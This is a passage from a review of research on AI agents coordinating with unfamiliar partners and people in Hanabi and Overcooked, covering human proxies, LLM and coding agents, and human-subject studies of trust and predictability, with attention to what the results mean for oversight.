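Researchers who want a more humanlike partner without recruiting people can use a human proxy. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four Hanabi proxies from records of more than 147,000 games played on a website for the game. The players all used the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies that players learn and combine.

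The researchers first trained neural networks to copy the human moves. Copying alone produced players that could fail badly in positions missing from the records. The two-player copies scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games with themselves, and the three-player copies scored zero in most of theirs. The networks then practised in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human moves, and afterwards almost never scored zero. The two-player bots averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, not far below the 23.4 that people averaged in the two-player games the researchers released.

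To check that the bots still played like people, the researchers compared them with human games that the copying stage had not used. The two-player bots' top-ranked move matched the person's move 63% of the time, and the person's move was among their top four 95% of the time. They gave hints about as often as people did and had similar information about the cards they played. They also worked well with the simpler copies, except in games where a copy collapsed.

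No person played with the bots. Dizdarević and colleagues call play with people "the ultimate validation" and leave it to future work. The bots also represent people who share a large set of written conventions, and a Hanabi beginner would be a very different partner.

The challenge keeps the bots on a server and allows each registered agent one run of 1,000 games, to stop researchers from tailoring agents to the bots. Off-Belief Learning at level four did best with two players. It averaged 21.04 without any human data, fairly close to the 22.76 the bots averaged among themselves. An agent trained as the best partner for a model that imitates human play came next with 19.41. Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play averaged about 14, and ordinary self-play 10. The researchers had no three-player version of Off-Belief Learning. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose its moves from a written description,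 scored highest with three players, averaging 14.62, though over only 100 games.

An optional second part of the challenge tests how well an agent predicts human moves, and it ranks the methods very differently. It uses cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when an agent gives low probability to the move a person made. Simple copying had the lowest penalty among the two-player entrants, at 0.86, but averaged only 2.12 points as a partner. The agent that averaged 19.41 points had a penalty of 10.82. So an agent can score well with human-like partners while giving very low probability to the moves people make. The challenge doesn't measure how well people can anticipate the agent, which an overseer needs to do.

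### An early failure with language models

Unlike the older methods, language models have general knowledge of what words and actions usually mean. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps them coordinate with unfamiliar partners in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They gave models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 written descriptions of nine small games. "Text agents" chose one move at a time, while "code agents" wrote a complete program for all the players in one attempt. The researchers stated in the prompts that the agents would play with unfamiliar partners.

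Both kinds of agent did poorly. In the pet game, Alice can always secure 5 points by removing the barrier, but many models risked signaling with the light instead. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently better and then used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural" meaning was "dog". As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy. It turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

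Code agents often relied on order. Some reasoned that "cat" comes before "dog" and "on" before "off", so turning the light on should mean "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite code. Each rule makes sense to the agent using it, but a partner who starts from another rule will be confidently wrong. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

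General knowledge helped in some games. In one game that rewards ordinary reasoning about what a hint implies, text agents matched human scores from an earlier study and used the same strategies as people. Code agents relied on sorting and position instead.

Hayler and colleagues also gave all the agents a short written principle, which they call a "coordination-friendly definition". The principle was to avoid any signalling scheme that the agents could swap for an equivalent one. With this in the prompt, agents consistently removed the barrier in the pet game. But it also made them too cautious in games that called for signals, and they stopped forming useful ones. It helped code agents much less than text agents.

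### Coding agents

Chirra and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, revisited the question in November 2026 with newer models and a better workflow. In each run, a coding agent has up to two hours to write a game-playing program, run it, study the results and revise it. The agent can see the rules and test its program in self-play, but it has no internet access and cannot read the simulator's source code or any other run's program. The finished program then plays without further help from the agent.

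Each model is run six times, with the instructions worded differently each time. In every run, it is told to write a program that will work with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions that work only when both players use the same program. The runs therefore share a principle much like the earlier coordination-friendly definition. The results are far better than those of the older methods. The table gives average OvercookedV2 scores as self-play / cross-play between seeds.

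| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
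| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

In the simple grounded kitchen, the coding agents score lower in self-play than ordinary self-play agents do, but their scores barely drop when they play with a stranger. One would expect this from agents that give up some score to use the button instead of a private code. Their high scores in the test-time kitchens are more surprising, because there the two programs have to settle on a signal while they play.

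In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 across seeds, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 7.0 in both. With imperfect memory, Astra's programs scored 6.5 in cross-play and Fable's scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in the same version, but over only 25 games, and none of them played with a program. With 16 cards, programs from both models reached 8.0 across seeds.

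Programs from different models also worked together, with Astra and Fable making the best pairs. Pairing different models is a stronger test than changing the seed, though both models have probably learned from much of the same public text. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models remembered the benchmark. Fable could name all six OvercookedV2 kitchens, but Astra could not name any, and neither could draw one exactly. They also designed two new kitchens. In one of them, Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 across seeds, while ordinary self-play agents scored 90 in self-play and 31 across seeds. Memory of the benchmark can't explain most of the result, although a shared approach to such games still might.

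Revision and better models probably explain the contrast with the earlier failure. The final programs had better average cross-play than the first attempts in all 30 comparisons. Even when Astra wrote a program in a single attempt, as the earlier code agents had, its cross-play beat the best older method in nine of ten settings. Weaker models remained unreliable. Even after revision, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 8 across seeds in the simple test-time kitchen. Chirra and colleagues did not rerun the nine small games. Hayler and colleagues found that newer models did not always do better in the pet game, where GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

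### Hanabi with written human conventions

People who play Hanabi together often agree on conventions before they start. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave coding agents a text describing the beginner-level H-group conventions. It explains, for example, how to tell which card a hint is about and which card to discard, normally the oldest one that no one has hinted at.

In tests, the resulting programs played with two kinds of human proxy: the two-player bots from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge and the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-made program that follows the H-group rules.

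| Agent | Self-play | Other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level four | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
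| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

With the written conventions, Fable's programs scored almost as well with the Will-Hanabi bot as the bot does with itself (21.05). With the bots trained on human games, they scored slightly worse than they had without the conventions. Models that had read the conventions also didn't always apply them correctly. In a separate quiz, four models scored 83% to 89% on recalling the conventions but 42% to 75% on worked examples. The weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 13.8 in self-play without the conventions and 1.5 with them.

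The coding agents still scored below the older methods in self-play and across seeds, perhaps because it is hard to write code that tracks everything that can be inferred over a long game. The hybrid method addresses this by training a neural network in self-play with an extra reward for choosing the move the code would have chosen. The network learns this tracking from experience, while the extra reward steers it towards the human conventions. The hybrid agents had the best scores with both kinds of bot.

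Conventions from a public text are more promising for oversight than conventions that agents invent, because a person can learn them too. In three-player games, the conventions include the "finesse", a hint to one player that prompts another player to play a connecting card first. The second player's move would look like a reckless guess to a newcomer, but anyone who has read the conventions could see the reason for it. Astra's programs completed 32% of the finesses available to them with the text and none without it.

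### Readable code and a record of revisions

Code agents may also help an overseer, because their policies are programs that a person can read. Hayler and colleagues state that text agents have no explicit policy to inspect, which makes them harder to interpret or modify than code agents. Neural networks do have an explicit policy, but it consists of numerical weights that few people could read.

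The programs that Chirra and colleagues reproduce contain rules that matter for oversight. In one test-time kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1's program changes its signal if the other cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps, or starts with the wrong ingredient after the signal has been steady for 10 steps. It changes the signal at most four times per game. One of Astra's programs lets its partner correct it. If the partner changes its signal after cooking has begun, the program can infer that the dish is wrong and set it aside instead of delivering it. One of Fable's Hanabi programs gives less weight to its interpretation of a partner's hints after one failed play, and stops relying on it after two. A reader could find these rules before the program had played a game, and could change the numbers.

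The models also had to keep a ledger of each hypothesis they tried, the test results, and their reasons for keeping or rejecting a revision. In one entry, Fable wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not read its signals, so it changed its program to switch signals when a partner seemed confused. In the next entry, it checked that slow partners didn't trigger needless switches. Fable noted in both entries that its program was still incompatible with one style of signalling, based on counting markers. An overseer would learn from such a ledger where the program was likely to fail, and a trained neural network does not normally come with one.

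This is a reasonable case for readable code, but neither paper tested it. No one asked people to read a program and then predict its next move, find a planted fault, or decide when to take over. Chirra and colleagues used only programs as partners and did the qualitative analysis themselves.

People may also find the code hard to read. Fable's programs average 316 lines and Astra's 182, much of it dense array arithmetic. The two best models wrote the most complex programs, as measured by a standard count of decision points adapted to include choices between computed values. Chirra and colleagues report using GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the policies. If specialists want a frontier model's help to read such code, a supervisor with a few minutes will probably need it too, and would then have to trust that model's explanation.

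One of Fable's programs weighs 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals and updates them after deliveries. A reader could understand every line of it and still not know what it will do with a new partner, because that depends on what the partner does. The ledger contains the reasons the model gave for its choices, but no one checked whether they were the real ones. The ledger's test results are easier to verify, because someone can run the programs again.

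Agents that perform better can also be harder for an overseer to understand. The hybrid agents that did best with the human proxies are neural networks. The code influenced their training but does not determine their moves, so reading it would give only a rough guide to what they do.

### The limits of programs as partners

Chirra and colleagues call good cross-play between seeds "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for coordinating with strangers. In their Hanabi results, a designer choosing between high-entropy agents and Fable's programs by seed-to-seed scores would have picked the worse partner. Agents trained with high entropy scored 24.43 with other seeds, close to the maximum of 25, but 11.64 with the bots trained on human games and 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Fable's programs scored only 19.50 across seeds without the conventions but did much better than the high-entropy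 agents with both kinds of bot.

The word "necessary" applies to training methods more than to individual agents, because a single training run might, by luck, produce an agent that uses the same conventions as a particular group of people.

Human proxies are a better test, but results vary between them. Off-Belief Learning averaged 19.70 with the bots trained on human games and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both kinds of bot descend from the H-group conventions. This may be because the trained bots tolerate unexpected moves better. Dizdarević and colleagues say their bots can recognise from such moves that a partner uses different conventions, whereas a program that applies fixed rules may keep misreading the same hint. Real people could resemble either kind of bot, and the same person might vary from game to game.

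The programs in these tests also don't remember earlier games. But a person who loses a game because of a confusing hint remembers it, and may ignore the next hint even if it is good.

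## Tests with human partners in the card game Hanabi

Agents that play Hanabi well with unfamiliar programs have done much worse with people. Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a training method that scrambles the card colours between partners. Agents trained this way in separate runs averaged about 22.5 points out of 25 when paired with each other, but one of them averaged 15.8 with people. The comparison agents trained in ordinary self-play, with the extra task of predicting which of their own cards were playable. They averaged 21.1 with partners from other runs, and one of them averaged 9.2 with people.

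Scores between programs therefore ranked the two methods correctly but understated the gap between them, which was 1.4 points with unfamiliar programs and 6.6 points with people. The 1.4-point gap comes from averages that leave out the worst agent in each group. With every agent included, the averages are 22.1 for Other-Play and 17.7 for self-play, and that 4.4-point gap would have been a clearer warning. But the self-play agent that played with people came from a separate set of agents, where it had averaged 21.0 with partners from other seeds, so its own record contained no such warning.

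In a small human test, twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, played one game with each agent and knew nothing about how either worked. Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, which is unlikely to be luck. Siu, Peña and colleagues criticised the test for using only two decks in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). That seems to be a misreading, since two was the number of people who played each deck.

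Even with the better agent, trained with Other-Play, the teams lost all three lives in 45% of their games. With the self-play agent, they lost all three in 85%. The points they scored in these games still counted, and scoring the games as zero would have lowered both averages considerably.

### Similar scores, different opinions

Hu and colleagues measured only scores, while Siu and colleagues also asked people what they thought of their partners. Siu's team compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that draw on common human conventions. They expected people to prefer Other-Play and score better with it, because it was trained to coordinate with unfamiliar partners and SmartBot wasn't designed for that.

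Twenty-nine people took part. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but in the direct comparison people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt they understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Their comments suggest this was because some people had given up on working with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. After the agent ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

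Scoring well with Other-Play didn't necessarily make people prefer it. Three players who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still chose the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Nineteen of the 29 players rated their own Hanabi experience at 6 or 7 out of 7, and they judged Other-Play much more harshly than the other ten did. On questions about teamwork, comfort and understanding, the less experienced players rated the two agents about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that an agent with unfamiliar habits prevents them from doing so. That would be a problem for oversight, since the people best qualified to supervise a system may also have the firmest expectations about how the work should be done.

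However, SmartBot plays by conventions that many experienced players already use, while Other-Play learned its conventions without any human examples. People may have liked SmartBot because they already knew some of its conventions, rather than because its author wrote the rules by hand. The experiment tested only one agent of each type, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

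### Eight agents and 241 people

A larger experiment tested whether measurements from games between AI agents can predict how people will rate an agent. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, recruited 241 people and paired each with two of eight AI agents. Participants played four games with each agent, the first for practice, and earned a dollar for each point of their average score.

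The set included three rule-based programs: SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The other five had learned to play. One trained with Other-Play, one trained with Any-Play, a method that rewards variety in training and resembles Fictitious Co-Play, and three were Off-Belief Learning agents from levels one, two and four. The table gives their average scores with other programs and how often they made two kinds of obvious mistake in those games.

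| Agent | Score with agents trained by the same algorithm | Score with other algorithms | Turns spent discarding a card known to be playable | Turns spent playing a card known to be unplayable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.0 | 16.4 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Any-Play | 22.0 | 16.1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level one | 21.2 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level two | 23.3 | 14.8 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
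| Off-Belief Learning, level four | 23.9 | 13.5 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| SmartBot | – | 10.4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| HolmesBot | – | 6.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| RandomBot | – | 1.6 | 4.1% | 0.1% |

After each set of games, people rated six statements about their partner, covering good teamwork, trust, whether the bot was predictable, whether the player understood the bot's intentions, whether the bot understood the player's, and whether the team would do well in future. Siu and colleagues added the answers together to get one teamwork rating, which they report on a scale from 0 to 35.

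Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest when paired with other algorithms, but people gave them low ratings. The Off-Belief Learning agents were among the highest rated, and people also scored better with them than with Other-Play or Any-Play. This showed that people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, a question left open in 2021.

Siu and colleagues then calculated how closely the ratings tracked each measure. A correlation of 0 means that two things have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Without RandomBot, the correlation between the teamwork rating and an agent's score with other algorithms was 0.047, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.234 for the agent's score with agents trained by the same algorithm and 0.203 for the score of the person's own team. A measure with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the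 variation in ratings. Including RandomBot raises the first correlation to 0.370, but mostly because an agent that moves at random scores badly with everyone and people rate it poorly.

The paper concludes that an agent's scores with other programs can predict its ratings better than its scores with people. The figures don't quite support this, because they come from different sets of agents. The figure for scores with other programs (0.234) covers only the five learned agents, since rule-based programs have no training seeds, while the figure for scores with people (0.203) covers seven agents.

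These correlations also depend on very few agents. Each agent has only one value for a measure taken from games between programs, so hundreds of ratings are compared with only five or seven values. Replacing one agent could change the result substantially. The scores with other algorithms also depend on the test pool, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. Their pool contained several self-play agents that share a base method with Other-Play, which may have raised Other-Play's score.

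The study is good evidence that people won't necessarily like the agent that scores best with other programs, but weaker evidence about which measure to use instead. Some measures of an agent's style predicted people's preferences a little better than scores did. The variety of an agent's actions had a correlation of 0.301 with how much people liked it, and people liked agents whose moves depended moderately on the partner's last move. But Siu and colleagues point out that variety might be unwelcome in other work, such as on a production line, where people could want a machine to do the same thing every time.

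### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

In 2025, Siu and colleagues found comparable ratings for SmartBot and Other-Play and described this as consistent with their earlier work. This seems to conflict with the 2021 results, in which people clearly preferred SmartBot. Elsewhere, the 2025 paper also describes Other-Play as an agent known for poor human ratings.

The most likely explanation is that the second group contained far more beginners. Only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, whereas about two thirds of the 2021 group rated theirs at 6 or 7. Beginners in 2021 rated the agents about equally, so a group made up largely of beginners should do the same. Siu and colleagues collected the data to check this but did not publish ratings by experience, so the explanation remains an inference.

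The two results also come from different questions. The clearest preference in 2021 came when people compared SmartBot and Other-Play directly. In 2025, people rated one partner at a time, and most who played with one of these agents never played with the other. Someone with no comparison may blame a confusing game on the cards or on their own inexperience.

### Moves that look like mistakes

To find out what people disliked, Siu and colleagues added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They told players to press it whenever a move seemed questionable and gave no examples.

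Some of the moves that people flagged were plainly bad. Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13% were for discarding a card that the agent had enough information to identify as playable. Of the clicks that followed a played card, 43% were for a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable. Both mistakes are rare in games between programs, as the table shows, so people seem to flag them disproportionately often. The comparison is rough because the clicks come from games with people.

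Such moves may do lasting damage to trust. Across the seven agents other than RandomBot, each extra percentage point of turns spent discarding a playable card was associated with a teamwork rating about 9 points lower. This figure should be read cautiously, because none of these agents made the mistake on more than 0.5% of its turns, which is only half a percentage point, and the agents also differed in many other ways.

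Obvious mistakes also do not explain some of the main results. SmartBot discarded known playable cards more often than Other-Play did, so this mistake cannot explain why people preferred SmartBot in 2021, unless the rates are very different in games with people. Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play and Any-Play had low ratings because they often played cards that could not fit. But these agents did so on 1.2% of turns, compared with 1.0% for the two higher-level Off-Belief Learning agents that people liked, and this mistake had no significant correlation with ratings once RandomBot was left out.

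Most of the flagged moves were not mistakes of either kind. People can see their partner's cards, so they may object when an agent throws away a valuable card, even if the agent had no way of knowing what it was. They may also flag a good move because they don't understand its purpose. Siu and colleagues give the example of the 37th move of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers first thought was an error and later recognised as the turning point of the game.

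Siu and colleagues recommend training agents to avoid moves that look bad, or explaining those moves to people in advance. Either would help a game partner, but explaining is much better for oversight. An agent that has learned to avoid odd-looking moves may be no easier to predict, and an odd move is sometimes the only sign a supervisor gets that something has gone wrong.

### Why people liked Off-Belief Learning agents

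Off-Belief Learning builds on the literal meaning of hints, which may suit people who have no prior agreements with their partner. The level-one agent spent 13% of its turns playing cards that its information showed were playable, more than any other agent that people tried. The level-four agent almost never discarded such a card.

Siu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, and later evidence complicates the first one. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) examined how much Off-Belief Learning agents rely on unstated meaning when they play with copies of themselves. They calculated how often an agent's plays should fail if it knew only what the hints literally revealed and what it could see, and compared this with how often the plays actually failed. The level-one agent had an expected failure rate of 7.8% and an actual rate of 6.3%, so it was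 reading its partner's hints almost literally. The level-four agent had an expected rate of 22.3% but an actual rate of 2.5%, because it inferred a good deal more from its partner's choices than the hints literally revealed.

If people like the higher levels too, literal play cannot be the only reason. The extra meanings may only need to be ones a sensible person might also assume, such as that a partner usually hints at a card because it is useful now. Other-Play can still leave codes that a sensible person would not assume.

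### Feeling that you understand

The conclusion most often drawn from these experiments is that people could not understand or predict an agent that they scored well with. The claim about understanding rests on what people felt, and the experiments hardly measured whether people could predict the agent. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a public account of the 2021 experiment, describes the players as finding their AI teammate "unpredictable". But the questionnaire items that the paper labels "predictability" asked whether the agent was reliable, and an unreliable partner can still be predictable, like a colleague who is always late.

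The 2025 questionnaire did include questions about whether the bot was predictable and whether the player understood its intentions. These answers matter most for oversight, but Siu and colleagues published only the combined rating, even in the appendix. A player who trusted the bot and got good results could give it a high total rating while understanding little of what it intended. At the end, Siu and colleagues also asked people which of their two partners was more predictable, but combined those answers with six others.

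In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers, and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. On the questionnaire item closest to predictability, human partners and Piers both averaged 3.7 out of 6, while Rainbow averaged 2.3. Rainbow also scored lower than Piers on three items about the partner's transparency, with averages of 2.1 to 2.4 compared with 3.3 to 3.7.

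So people can find a program as predictable as a human partner. But Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers and hadn't been trained to play with strangers. Its low ratings show what happens when an agent adapts to one partner and then meets another, not that Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning would do as badly. The students also learned whether each partner was a person or a program just before rating it, which may have influenced their answers.

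None of these experiments measured how often people correctly predicted an agent's next move. Players' feelings may not reflect their accuracy, since they may feel lost but still predict most moves correctly, or feel comfortable but be wrong about the few that matter. People who like an agent may also watch it less carefully.

### Measuring what people do with a hint

Fukushima and colleagues also offer a measure that doesn't depend on questionnaires. They call it the convention gap, and it is the difference between the expected and actual failure rates of the cards people play. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave a 40% chance that a card will fail, but people who play such cards fail only 15% of the time. The convention gap is then 25 percentage points, and the players have probably inferred more from their partner's choice of hints than the hints' literal content.

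They applied this to 2,040 games that 228 people had played with three rule-based agents for a 2017 study, and to games between pairs of people on a Hanabi website. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. The third, Outer, simply gives informative hints.

| Partner | Expected misplays by the person | Actual misplays | Convention gap (percentage points) |
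|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three agents but misplayed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. All 22 people who played at least three games with both agents had a larger gap between the risks they took and how often they misplayed when playing with Full, so the difference wasn't due to different people playing with different agents. Comparing each person's games this way also guards against the influence of two enthusiasts who made more than half of the human moves.

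Outer's hints ruled out the most possibilities across a player's hand, but when people played a card immediately after one of its hints, they failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% with Full or Intentional. A more informative hint can therefore be less useful if the listener assumes it has a purpose it doesn't have. An AI that reports a great deal about its work could confuse a supervisor in the same way.

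This is better evidence of successful communication than a rating, but it measures what people infer about their own cards rather than how well they predict the agent's actions. They may not even need to think about the agent's intentions. Fukushima and colleagues wrote a program that always played the card its partner had just hinted at. When they paired it with a program that hinted at playable cards, the gap was 15.5 points. People who followed the same rule would appear to understand their partner very well. The human games also involved only rule-based agents, so the measure hasn't yet been used to test whether training an agent with unfamiliar partners helps people read its hints.

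### What human players agree on beforehand

In all these tests, people could not agree on conventions with their AI partner beforehand or discuss what went wrong afterwards. Human players commonly do both, as Siu and colleagues noted in 2021. A poor score or low rating may therefore reflect the lack of preparation as much as any fault in the agent.

People also struggle with human strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) matched 56 players of mixed ability with expert human partners and with two bots trained on records of human games. Nobody could chat, and random usernames hid the partners' identities. The players averaged 14.5 points with the human experts, 16.7 with one bot and 17.2 with the other. A game scored zero after the third mistake, so these averages aren't comparable with the 15.8 for Other-Play.

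The average combines opposite results for beginners and experts. Beginners scored 9.1 with the human experts and more than 14 with either bot, while experts scored 23.1 with other experts and 19.3 with the better bot. The paper attributes this to the few well-known sets of conventions that experts follow, which make them predictable to each other. How easily a person can follow an expert's moves therefore depends on whether they know the conventions. "Understandable to people" is too vague a goal for training unless the designer specifies which people, and what they already know.

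Experience with a particular agent may also help. In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, switching between the two bots and knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with the better bot and 21.2 with the other. These were different experts from those who played single games, and they were paid for each point, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. An overseer would usually supervise the same system many times, so a first game with an unfamiliar bot is a harder test than overseeing a familiar system.

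A designer can also tell people how an agent plays. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used written instructions to steer Hanabi agents towards particular strategies during training. People coordinated much better with these agents when they knew the instruction. For oversight, this may be more practical than expecting someone to follow an agent with no preparation, provided the agent does what its instruction describes.

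## Tests with human partners in the cooking game Overcooked

Overcooked players can often ignore each other, unlike Hanabi players, who depend on each other's hints. In most kitchens, one cook can fetch the onions, fill the pot and deliver the soup while the other stands still, and both receive the points. A good team score may therefore come from an agent that works alone, or from a person who has learned to adapt to the agent.

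In the usual version, a soup takes three onions and a dish, and earns 20 points. Three of the standard kitchens matter most here. Coordination Ring is a tight loop where cooks walking in opposite directions collide. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, and cooks can carry onions around the counter or pass them across it. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks, so neither can make a soup alone.

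### Training with a model of human play

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, created this version of the game to find out whether agents need to learn about people before working with them. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, trained a neural network to copy the human moves, and then trained an agent to score as high as possible with that copy as its partner. They compared this agent with others trained in self-play or in a population of agents that played with one another.

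Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human copy scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. It had led by a wider margin in tests with a human proxy trained on separate recordings.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller with people because people adapt and the proxy doesn't. For example, a self-play agent that had picked up a soup in a small kitchen always stepped right and then down, even if someone was standing in the way. People worked this out and kept clear. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually played as if traffic went in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

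These observations are informal, but they cast some doubt on the hope that a good partner will also be predictable. People seem to have predicted the self-play agent because it was so rigid. An agent that adjusts to its partner may be more pleasant to work with but harder to predict, since its next move depends on what the person does.

Carroll and colleagues tested how well each agent's own way of playing predicted what people would do, and self-play agents were poor predictors. They didn't test how well people could predict the agents.

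### Fictitious Co-Play with people

Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people. This method trains an agent with a pool of partners that includes early, unskilled copies. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two rounds, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most dishes on average, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a copy of human play. That agent came ahead of one trained by self-play. Tests with a human proxy had ranked the three methods in the same order, so in this experiment the best agent could have been identified without live participants.

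Without the early copies, the agent's average fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7 with the human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. It also did significantly worse with people. One likely reason is that people spend much of a round standing still, which skilled self-play partners rarely do. An agent trained only with fast, competent partners may fail to keep working when someone stops to think. This finding is useful for oversight because a supervisor will often be slower than the agent.

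People preferred the agent trained on human play to one trained in a mixed population, even though teams delivered about as many dishes with either. Their comments suggest that the way the agents moved mattered. One person noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the person, while others got "stuck" until the person moved away.

In kitchens with two cooking pots, Strouse and colleagues also compared how often players used each one. The Fictitious Co-Play agent used its favourite pot about 55% of the time, close to the human figure of 57%, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The researchers interpret this as a sign of flexibility, and it probably is, but it also made the agent's next choice of pot harder to predict than the other agents' choices. They asked participants which partner they preferred, but not whether they could tell what it was about to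 do.

### Generating more varied partners

A pool of training partners contains a limited number of playing styles. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method meant to add styles that the pool lacks. GAMMA trains a neural network on recorded games to summarise a player's style as a short list of numbers. Changing those numbers produces a new partner with a different style, often between the styles in the recordings. The agent then trains with a new partner in every game. The "human-adaptive" version also uses a small amount of human data to choose styles closer to those of real people.

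Eighty people played one-minute rounds with nine kinds of agent in random order. The researchers used Counter Circuit and a harder version of it in which players can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average scores of the main agents.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Kitchen with two soups |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 34 |
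| GAMMA, based on that pool | 58 | 65 |
| More varied pool (MEP) | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA, based on the MEP pool | 81 | 88 |
| Copy of human play | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, based on human play | 60 | 78 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | 91 | 93 |

Human-adaptive GAMMA had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but based on the scores in the table, it led by 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead is not statistically significant.

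Contrary to what Strouse and colleagues had found, Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than the agent trained with a copy of human play. Liang's team used a pool of 24 partners instead of 96, and their human copy had more recordings to learn from. Either difference could explain some of the reversal. We therefore can't reliably predict how well a particular agent will work with people from the name of its training method.

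Tests with a human proxy correctly showed that training with generated partners worked better than training with the original pools, but they did not show the advantage of the human-adaptive version. With the proxy, that version did no better than the agent trained with a copy of human play, but with people in Counter Circuit it scored 91 and the other agent scored 54. Liang and colleagues explain that an agent trained with one copy of human play learns to exploit the quirks of such copies, which helps it with a similar proxy but not with a person.

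Such copies also miss part of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared them with human players by the share of the team's deliveries a player made and the share of the onions that player put in the pots. People divided the work in ways that the copies never did. A proxy can therefore be least reliable for measuring who is doing the work.

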